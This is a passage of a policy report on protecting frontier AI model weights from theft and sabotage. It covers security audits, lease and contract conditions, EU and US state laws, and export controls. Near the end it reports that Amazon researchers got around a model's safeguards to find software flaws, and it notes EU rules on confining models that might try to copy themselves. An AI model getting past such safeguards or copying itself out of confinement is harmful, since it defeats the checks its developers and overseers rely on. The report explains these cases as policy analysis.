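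The auditors mostly check samples of records, which is a good way to find common mistakes. Suppose a company has approved 1,000 requests for access, 50 of them improperly. An auditor who checks 25 at random has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one bad approval. If an attacker has planted a single false approval, the chance of finding it is 2.5 percent, and an attacker who got in without leaving a record would not show up in any sample.

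An ordinary audit also doesn't test whether the company could resist an opponent who studies it for a year, bribes its cleaners and alters its hardware before delivery. A certificate is still worth having because the audit checks basic controls, such as removing former employees' accounts, and a site without them won't stop a state.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

A full assessment report would be very useful to a thief, and publishing it would save an intelligence service months of work. The report might contain the guards' response times, the cameras' blind spots, the names of the 50 people and a list of unrepaired faults.

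If a company publishes none of its security assessments, outsiders have to trust that its sites are secure. Publishing selectively may be worse. Suppose a weak site has a 30 percent chance of passing any one assessment, and the results are independent. If the company commissions four assessments and publishes only the best, it has a 76 percent chance of being able to publish a pass.

The most workable compromise is a confidential assessment with a public summary. Before the assessment starts, the company should commit to publishing the summary, and the assessor should write it.

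| Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|
| Which sites, models and kinds of attack the assessor covered | Floor plans, network diagrams and guard schedules |
| The mock attackers' time, budget and starting access | The route they took |
| The security level the assessor found | The names of people with sensitive access |
| How many serious faults the assessor found, and how many remain after 90 days | What the remaining faults are |
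| Who chose the assessor and who paid | Employees' interview answers |

Publishing the number of unrepaired faults puts pressure on the company to finish the repairs. Attackers would learn that there are faults to find, but a capable state will assume so anyway. If even the number seems too sensitive, the company could publish it after a six-month delay.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to test power plants' guards at least once every three years, including with mock attacks. It also required an annual report to Congress in classified and unclassified versions. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries to draw lessons for AI developers. A voluntary scheme can use the same kind of tests, but it has no regulator that can require a site to undergo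 them.

Assessors bring risks too. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) has published a matrix of the risks of giving outsiders access to frontier AI that lists their severity and possible controls. RUSI does not claim that the list is complete, and it wants evaluators and cybersecurity researchers to work more closely together. For a site assessment, the simplest precaution is to keep the full report on a computer inside the site. Assessors can read and write it there and leave with only the summary. They should also go through the same vetting as staff with similar access, because a spy could learn more from one assessment than from years as an ordinary employee.

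It is hard to keep an assessor independent, because a firm that depends on an AI company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An industry body or government agency could choose the firm while the company pays, and a different firm could repeat part of the work every few years. The assessor should also not be paid to make the repairs. If the company and the assessor disagree about a serious fault, a government specialist with the right clearance could read the full report and publish a one-line opinion on who is right.

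## Security conditions on government land, funding and contracts

A government without the power to order inspections can still ask for them as part of a deal. Frontier developers want land, electricity, permits, loans and contracts, and an agency can offer any of these on condition that the company protects its site to an agreed standard. Because the company is free to refuse, the agency often needs no new law.

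Such deals are especially important in the United States, where the federal government has ruled out a more direct approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to over-regulate. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order favours voluntary cooperation and expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for developing or distributing AI models.

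Companies won't buy enough security without outside pressure, partly because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Nevo's essay for IFP adds that a company may lose ground if it pays for strong security and its rivals don't.

As a hypothetical example, suppose better security costs a developer $500 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The security is then worth $200 million to the company and $2.2 billion to society, so the company won't buy it on its own. It will if the government offers something worth more than $300 million in return. But if the developer can find a private site that is nearly as good, federal land is worth little extra to it, and the government can't ask for much in exchange.

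### Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed the most detailed American attempt at such a deal on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The sites were to be fully working by the end of 2027.

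The order defined "lab-security measures" as steps against unauthorized access and against threats to a data centre's operation or the integrity of what it stores. The definition therefore covered sabotage and tampering as well as theft. The order defined model weights separately.

The order required applicants to submit a plan of proposed security measures, "including personnel and material access requirements". It didn't explain this phrase, which presumably meant rules on who could enter and what they could carry in or out. It also set no minimum for background checks, so each applicant would have proposed its own. The two departments then had to consider security as one of 16 listed criteria when they chose the winners.

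The lease stage had the strongest security conditions. The lease had to require companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that protected their property, "including AI model weights". The standards applied to anything developed, modified, used or stored at the site. If a company trained a model on federal land and then copied it to a private data centre, the government could have argued that the duty to protect the weights also covered the copy.

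Leaseholders also had to report their investors and exclude anyone whom the departments considered a national security risk. They had to sign an agreement to research the risks of models at the site jointly with the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST since renamed CAISI. Within a year, the Defense Department had to issue regulations to protect the computing hardware, with penalties for violations, and the Energy Department had to impose substantially the same rules on its land.

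The order left the choice of standards to NIST, which had few to choose from for frontier AI in early 2025. The SL5 draft, RAND's SL3 controls and NIST's own draft for AI data centres all came out in 2026.

The timetable also set deadlines before the rules were due. Applications would have closed by the end of April 2025, but the lease terms weren't due until 30 June, so applicants would have had to design and price a site without knowing the standards. The hardware regulations were due on 14 January 2026, two weeks after the target date for starting construction, so a builder who had already ordered the servers might have needed to change them.

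### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days, with one sentence in its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" in the old order. The complaint did not concern the protection of model weights, but the revocation also removed the order's security terms.

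The new order keeps the offer of land. The Departments of Energy and the Interior offer suitable sites to data-centre projects, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe. It would justify searching a tenant's lorries at the gate, but it doesn't clearly cover the security of the tenant's model weights.

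The new order has no terms on protecting model weights, vetting staff or securing labs. It doesn't stop an agency from writing such terms into a lease, so how well a site on federal land is protected now depends largely on what each agency negotiates.

### The Energy Department's four sites

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, while the Biden order was still in force. On 24 July, the day after the revocation, the department chose four of them, according to GAIN's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). The four sites, all with a history of nuclear work, are Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

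The department then asked companies for proposals, starting with Idaho in September. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the deadlines as 7 November 2025 for Idaho, 1 December for Oak Ridge, 6 December for Savannah River and 30 January 2026 for Paducah. These solicitations all came after the revocation, so the department never offered the four sites on Biden's terms.

On 20 July, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, announced that it had selected Amentum, a government contractor, for negotiations over a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The data centre would have about two gigawatts of its own power generation. The selection is not a final award, and any lease still depends on security evaluations and other approvals.

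A company like Amentum may build a data centre on government land and let another company train models in it. The government's lease would then be with the developer, while the tenant would own the model weights. Unless the lease requires the developer to pass on its security duties, the tenant could have the fewest obligations of any company on the site, even though its weights are the most valuable asset there.

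### The terms at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's solicitation for Oak Ridge, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), is a good example of what the department asks for. It offers about 245 acres in two areas. One is beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory but outside its fence, and a state highway divides it. The other includes the site of a demolished uranium-enrichment plant, where a museum next door receives visitors every day and neighbouring landowners share the internal roads.

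Neither area has site-specific security rules or access restrictions, so a nuclear agency's ownership of the land does not in itself protect a developer's site. The developer has to pay for any perimeter fence the government considers necessary, and it would need to plan its own guards and gates around the traffic.

Every applicant must submit a security plan covering "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". After choosing a winner, the department expects to refine the plan with the company, using existing standards. It will then review security throughout the lease. If it finds a new risk, it can demand more safeguards, and it can end the lease if the company can't reduce a serious risk enough.

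The security plan clause doesn't specify a standard or security level. It also doesn't mention model weights or background checks, though both could come under "other" risks. Applicants could therefore satisfy the clause with plans for very different levels of protection.

Security also has little weight in the scoring. The department gives the most weight to what the government gets in return for the land and to the applicant's finances. The security plan is one of 17 parts of the project plan, which is one of the two least important factors. However, the department can reject an applicant over a security risk regardless of the applicant's score. In practice, an applicant must meet the department's minimum for security but gains little by offering much more.

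The rules on foreign influence are much more specific. An applicant must be an American company with majority American ownership and control. Companies on certain government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies, can't take part. Applicants must disclose their own and their partners' foreign connections, and report changes within 15 business days. The department can require a company to remove an individual from the project, and nobody can appeal its decision.

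These rules would catch a hostile investor more easily than a dishonest engineer. Linwei Ding worked for Google, an American company with no disqualifying owner, so a review of its shareholders would not have found him. The power to exclude individuals could help, but only if someone at the company or the department already had a reason to suspect them.

Ordinary property terms let government staff enter the site at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. This conflicts with the SL5 draft's rule that people without the highest clearance need an escort, so the lease should say which officials may enter a Red Zone and who escorts them. Applicants also email their proposals, which the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies can mark parts as confidential, but the department ultimately decides what to release. A sensible applicant would therefore describe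 its level of protection in the proposal and show the floor plans later, in person.

### Loans and other money

The Department of Energy can offer loans as well as land. Its Loan Programs Office lends up to 80 percent of the eligible cost, for up to 30 years, of energy projects, which can include power supplies for data centres. The office could check a project's security as well as its accounts while it monitors the loan.

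Combining the two offers is difficult, however. Federal law restricts loan guarantees for projects that rely on certain other federal support, and the Department of Energy warns that land offered below the market rate may count as such support. An agency that offered cheap land in return for stronger security could therefore make it harder for the same developer to borrow for its power station.

Executive Order 14318 also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative of loans, grants and tax incentives for large data-centre projects. A project can qualify by meeting any one of several tests, which include adding more than 100 megawatts of demand, committing at least $500 million and protecting national security. It can therefore qualify without meeting the national security test.

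### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's Executive Order 14363 launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build a shared scientific research platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, government datasets and AI models. Because the government is offering partners access to its own machines and data, it needs protection from them as well as from outsiders.

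The order requires the platform to meet the applicable rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. It also requires strict vetting of users and outside collaborators before they get access, and common security rules for their use of data, models and computers. The department must decide what the vetting involves, and it would make sense to check a contractor who administers the system more thoroughly than a chemist who wants to run one public model.

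In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreements won't necessarily make the companies' own sites safer, because the order's rules apply to the platform. For example, an engineer could pass a government check to use a national laboratory's supercomputer, then return to an office where hundreds of colleagues can read the company's most sensitive code.

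The Mission could still help indirectly. If the department develops a fast way to vet AI researchers, including foreign nationals, companies could ask to use it for weight custodians. This would be a practical test of the vetting help that the White House told agencies to explore in 2026.

### Section 1513 and defence contracts

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to create a physical and cyber security framework for the AI it buys, and then to put the framework's requirements into its contracts. The framework must address insiders, compromised supply chains, tampering and theft, with particular attention to the most capable systems.

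The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it counts model weights as part of the technology to protect. It can therefore cover a developer's staff and buildings, which a rule about the finished software would not. But a supplier has no new duty until the department changes its purchasing rules or writes the requirements into a particular contract. The act called for a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Congress could set a firmer deadline or change the requirements in the defence authorization act it passes nearly every year.

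The most important detail will be which copies of the weights a contract covers. Suppose the department uses a model on an isolated government network while the developer keeps an identical copy on its main training cluster. A clause that protects only the government's copy would do little to prevent theft, because a spy would target the training cluster instead. The clause needs to cover every copy of the weights, including those that serve other customers.

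A contract also has to be valuable enough to justify the cost of its security requirements. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company would lose money by meeting a $500 million requirement for one such contract alone. It might still accept the requirement because the same safeguards protect its commercial business, or because it hopes for larger contracts later. The department may have to pay part of the cost of expensive measures such as a new building.

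### Deals in the Gulf and Europe

Governments have made similar bargains abroad. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the two companies also made a binding agreement on security practices, which they negotiated in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

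In the Gulf, the leverage to impose security conditions comes from access to American chips. This leverage is stronger than that from land because a developer has few other places to get the chips. It weakens once the chips arrive, unless the seller can withhold spare parts, software updates or the next shipment.

Britain's AI Growth Zones offer developers faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, and the European Union plans to help pay for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. Both programmes could require a security plan from developers before giving them any support. A shared European or transatlantic standard would stop companies from choosing the country with the weakest security requirements.

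### Comparing the American arrangements

The four main American arrangements differ most in whom they bind and what the government can do about a breach.

| | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge solicitation | Genesis Mission | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government offers | Land and faster permits | Land | Supercomputers and data | Defence contracts |
| Who is bound | Companies that build, own or run the site | The leaseholder and its partners | Users and outside partners | Companies supplying or hosting AI |
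| Personnel | Applicants propose access rules | Foreign-connection checks; power to exclude people | Vetting before access | Insider threats |
| Materials and hardware | Applicants propose access rules; hardware regulations | Supply-chain risks in the security plan | Supply-chain rules | Counterfeit parts and tampering |
| Cyber | Standards chosen by NIST, covering weights | Plan based on existing standards | Federal standards | Framework covering theft of weights |
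| Enforcement | Lease terms and penalties | Extra safeguards or loss of the lease | Refusal of access | Contract terms |
| Result | Revoked in July 2025 | Proposals closed in December 2025 | Agreements with 24 organisations | Report to Congress due in June 2026 |

Ending a lease is a severe penalty. At Oak Ridge, the leaseholder would normally have to remove its buildings and restore the land at its own expense. An agency is unlikely to end the lease of a data centre worth billions over a minor lapse such as an unlocked door, and the company knows it. Smaller penalties would be more believable, such as a daily charge until the company fixes the problem, or a ban on bringing new models to the site.

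### Proposals for deeper state help

In an essay for IFP, Nevo proposes that the government go well beyond setting conditions and run a national "sprint" of two to three years towards SL5. The White House would lead it, and the work would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and joint security operations. The aim is to have the tools ready before anyone needs them. Companies would not have to use them all immediately, so preparation need not slow their research.

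Only a state can provide some of this help. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit people at a particular company or has compromised one of its suppliers. Without that information, the company could spend years looking in the wrong place. Nevo wants agencies to collect intelligence on threats to AI systems, share it with companies and speed up clearances for the key staff who would receive it. Only a few people at each company would need these clearances, so this would be much easier than clearing every researcher.

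Nevo also proposes quarterly mock attacks by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and a real employee's access. These would fill a gap in private testing. But an agency might hesitate to use its best secret flaws on a company, since the defenders could discover them and tell the software's maker. A test without those flaws would still be useful, as long as nobody claimed the site had withstood the agency's full capabilities.

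For hardware, the government would share tampering protections it has so far kept to itself, and pay for laboratories to test AI equipment. It would trace the supply chain down to individual components and perhaps keep a reserve of critical parts, like the national oil reserve. The reserve seems the least convincing part of the plan when applied to AI chips, which go out of date within a few years. It would work better for transformers, pumps and other parts that change slowly.

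The largest proposal is a government-owned SL5 data centre, run with private companies as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. Nevo expects it to cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large new ones. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need stronger protection than its developer could provide.

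Starting with a pilot is sensible because it would show whether researchers can work under such rules before the government commits to the full cost. But moving a model to the pilot site would protect it only if the developer also deleted or secured every copy left behind.

### Favouritism

Large sites with enough electricity are scarce, so a company that gets one has an advantage over its rivals. If the government also provides intelligence, cleared staff and a secure building, the few companies it chooses could become very hard to compete with. Smaller developers have particular reason to worry about security rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

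Biden's order tried to limit this. The departments had to consult the Attorney General about competition and choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if they received a suitable one. Leaseholders also had to plan to offer spare computing power to small firms on equal terms. These protections ended along with the security terms.

The process at Oak Ridge gives officials wide discretion. The Department of Energy can reject an incomplete proposal without explaining what was missing, and it can narrow the pool of applicants without telling them. Even if every official acts honestly, a losing company can't easily tell whether its security was inadequate or someone preferred its rival. It would help to publish a minimum security standard, have an outside assessor decide which companies meet it, and give written reasons to those that fail. The department could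 then use price and other criteria to choose among the companies that passed.

### Secrecy and state control

Officials and companies will agree on most security terms in private, partly to keep details from attackers. But if the public doesn't know even the level of protection, it can't tell whether the government traded valuable land for real security or for a promise to follow ordinary business practice. A public summary of a confidential assessment would answer that question.

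A government can also use security conditions to obtain other things. Biden's order would have required companies that took federal land to support the use of AI for national security and intelligence, and to commit to giving the government access to models developed there. A developer might accept guards and inspections but object to military uses of its model. Putting both demands in one lease makes it hard to accept only the security measures.

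Shared security operations would also give the state detailed knowledge of how to enter a company's systems, because an agency that tests the defences every three months learns where they fail. If the state owns the building, it can also lock the company out. RAND's warning about governments that have misused power at home applies here. In June 2026, a sudden licence rule led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, which suggests that American companies can't assume official decisions will be gradual or predictable.

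The opposite risk is that a company controls a dangerous model with almost no public oversight. Refusing all state help wouldn't solve that, and it would leave the company to face foreign intelligence agencies alone. A better safeguard is to separate the government's roles. The agency that tests a site should not decide who gets contracts, and it should be allowed to use what it learns only for repairs. Congress or a court should be able to check that the agency follows these limits.

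### Slow procurement

NNSA asked for proposals for the Savannah River project on 30 September 2025 and took almost ten months to choose a company, Amentum, to negotiate with. According to the Oak Ridge solicitation, a data centre should need six to 18 months of development and one to two years of construction. If Savannah River took the same time, and Amentum had signed a lease on the day it was selected, the data centre would open between January 2028 and January 2030. The SL5 draft's target is 2028 or 2029, so even a fairly quick project could miss it.

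Security causes only part of this delay, because environmental reviews, arranging power and construction take time on any large site. Agencies could save months by using one standard security plan for all four sites and letting applicants reuse assessments they have already passed. They could also begin with help that requires no construction, such as sharing intelligence.

A developer in a hurry can instead build on private land with private money. The companies that most dislike security rules have the strongest reason to do this, so voluntary conditions may attract developers that were already careful and miss the ones that cause the most concern. The government needs a law to bind companies that don't want its land, funding or contracts.

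## Security duties in law and export rules

Laws in the European Union and some American states bind frontier developers even if they seek nothing from a government. None requires a site to reach a particular RAND security level. Most require a developer to write down how it protects its models and follow what it wrote, which can be a much weaker duty than having to reach a set level.

A law that required every company to publish a security plan and follow it would reward companies for promising little. A company that promised only to review access to its weights once a year, and did so, would comply even if 1,000 people could copy the weights. A company that promised to meet all 262 of RAND's SL3 controls but met only 250 would break the law, although its weights would be far safer. Requiring companies to reach a given level of security would remove this reward, but a regulator would then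 have to choose the level, keep it up to date and check that companies meet it.

### What makes security rules hold

Other dangerous industries have tried both kinds of duty. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security rules for American nuclear plants, chemical sites, health care, defence contractors and other fields, and conducted 17 interviews. They found that companies followed the rules when there was a capable overseer, clear requirements, independent checks and believable penalties, and complied less when any of these was weak.

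Without independent checks, organizations can fail to meet basic security requirements. For years the US health department mostly let hospitals and insurers assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own computer security, and a 2019 audit found some without multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

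An overseer also needs enough staff. The number of people investigating breaches of the health rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. The rules cover more than a million organisations, or about 17,000 for each of those 60 investigators. Frontier AI is much easier to oversee in this respect, because a regulator could visit every developer in a year.

The government set 18 security objectives for chemical sites, let each site propose how to meet them, and reviewed the plans. This suits varied sites, since a fence makes sense around a factory but not around a university laboratory. But officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the law behind the programme expired in 2023, so the agency can no longer enforce the programme. Enforcement is more durable for nuclear operators, because they need a licence to run a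 plant and the regulator can suspend it.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which approach produces the best security, because few organisations publish data on how well their defences work. Their evidence is about whether companies follow rules, and a company can fully comply with a bad rule. One security expert they interviewed warned that companies with detailed checklists may complete every item and assume they are secure.

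### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The detailed guidance was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

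That guidance is the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code or prove in some other way that they comply with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the act.

A company that signs must define a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This is close to the aim of SL3. The goal covers foreign intelligence services only if the company says it expects them to attack, so a developer that doesn't want to pay for SL4 has a reason to leave them out.

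An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, including background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, training in recognising insider threats, and confinement of models that might try to copy themselves. Companies must also inspect data centres for unauthorised people and devices, and limit who can enter. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example of a company policy based mainly on the code, adds encryption of the weights and limits on unmonitored access by staff. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change.

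The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers old checkpoints and backups that people forget. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, but a saboteur could still do a lot of damage at a site that trains exempt models.

As proof, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the market. The report must state the security goal, describe the defences and explain how they meet that goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The company must also share any available review by outside security specialists, as far as confidentiality allows.

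The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent requests for information on security practices. A company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine under the act. The maximum fine for most breaches of the rules on these models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to make strong security cheaper than a fine for many developers.

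Of the AI rules in force, the EU's come closest to the pattern that Mitch and colleagues found effective. They cover few companies, set an objective that each must meet, and carry serious fines. Their weak point is checking compliance, because the Commission can demand documents and technical access to a model, but neither would reveal that a fire exit at the data centre doesn't trigger an alarm. By requesting information, the Commission can catch a company that lies or has no plan, but it will miss one that sincerely overrates its security.

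The act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A model used only inside the company to automate research may fall outside it, even though SL5 is mainly intended for such models.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These companies must publish, follow and annually review a framework that includes how they use cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

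SB 53 makes each company's own promises binding but sets no security level of its own. A company can meet the clause on model weights without promising background checks, guards or a cap on outgoing data. It may also redact details to protect its security or trade secrets if it explains the type of redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 clearly covers models that a company uses only internally.

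The duty to report incidents has a large gap, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly ran it in its own country, the developer would probably not have to tell the state. A report of that theft would be very useful to other developers, which may have the same supplier or weakness.

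California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company that saved $500 million by neglecting security would have to be fined the maximum 500 times to lose what it saved. It probably wouldn't owe any fine unless it had also broken its own framework or lied about it. Companies are more likely to be swayed by publicity, and by lawyers who insist that staff follow the framework. Those lawyers may also advise the company to promise less in it. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks vague even before any was legally binding.

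New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version closely follows California's law, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to administer the act. This could matter more than the larger fines, since that regulator has long experience supervising reluctant companies.

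Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, which California's law does not. Hospitals and defence contractors both looked much better before anyone checked them, which is a strong argument for the requirement. How much an audit achieves depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who has only the company's own framework can find broken promises, but has no basis for failing a company that promised too little. An audit against RAND's SL3 controls would instead show how well the site is protected.

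State laws may also not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a developer builds its security programme only to satisfy California or New York law, the legal duty behind it could disappear within a few years, as it did for chemical companies in 2023.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

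Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). A company that publicly claimed to follow it and didn't might break consumer-protection law, but the case would be about the false claim, not the weak security.

| | Who is covered | Duty on security | Proof | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
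| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Adequate protection; under the code, a goal that includes insiders | Report to the AI Office, answers to its requests | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework and follow it | The framework, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
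| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Much the same as California | The framework, faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls | External auditor, board committee | None |

The electricity industry once relied on a similar arrangement. An industry body set voluntary standards for the reliability and security of the American grid but could not enforce them, and some companies did not fully follow them. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress gave the body power to penalise companies. Mitch and colleagues therefore rate self-regulation with government help low on both security and likely compliance. They rate government-enforced standards high on both, but also as the most costly to industry.

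The accord's external auditor is still a useful idea. If all six companies let the same auditor test their sites against the same controls and published the level found, customers and insurers could apply some of the pressure the government no longer applies. The results will be hard to compare if each company chooses its own auditor and test.

### Export control of weights

Export rules govern who may receive a technology and where, so they can affect a site's staff and any copies of its model weights held abroad, even when no security law does. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could store such weights abroad without an individual licence, but only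 in facilities that met the rule's security conditions.

This was the closest the federal government has come to a general security standard for weights, because it applied even to companies without federal land or contracts. It would not have protected a copy that stayed in the United States, where most American developers keep their main training clusters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, nobody enforces the storage conditions. The difference would matter if a later government wanted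 to revive them, because starting to enforce an existing rule is quicker than writing a new one.

### When a foreign employee's access counts as an export

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco examined controlled weights, that would count as an export to India.

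A developer needs a licence to share technology with foreign staff only if the rules restrict that technology for their country. The diffusion rule would have created a category for model weights on the control list. Without that category, a developer probably needs no licence for most foreign staff to work with the weights, unless BIS orders otherwise.

Whether access counts as a release also depends on what the employee can see. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to weights is probably a release, because the weights are the technology itself. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. A narrow software interface to the weights may therefore reduce a company's legal exposure as well as the risk of theft.

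### The June 2026 directive

Commerce took a much broader view in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells a single exporter that it needs a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the requirement, which covered exports of either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located.

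According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It applied to foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same flaws. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding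 to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders can't judge how serious the danger was.

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That statement leaves no licence requirement in place, although S&P Global (2026) later called the reversal partial. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that it says blocks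 the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Its only promise about a security standard was to help develop a voluntary one for the industry. The order was based on fear of foreign intelligence services, but it ended without any published requirement to protect the weights from them.

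### Whether the directive was lawful

Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented and adds that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that some members doubt BIS already can.

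The government's best argument is distillation, in which a rival collects enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. Harvard Law Review counters that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. This comparison seems right for a single user, but it is less convincing for an organised group that sends millions of questions and can copy much of what makes the model valuable.

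A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had, and Commerce could send another such letter on the same disputed grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know BIS has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

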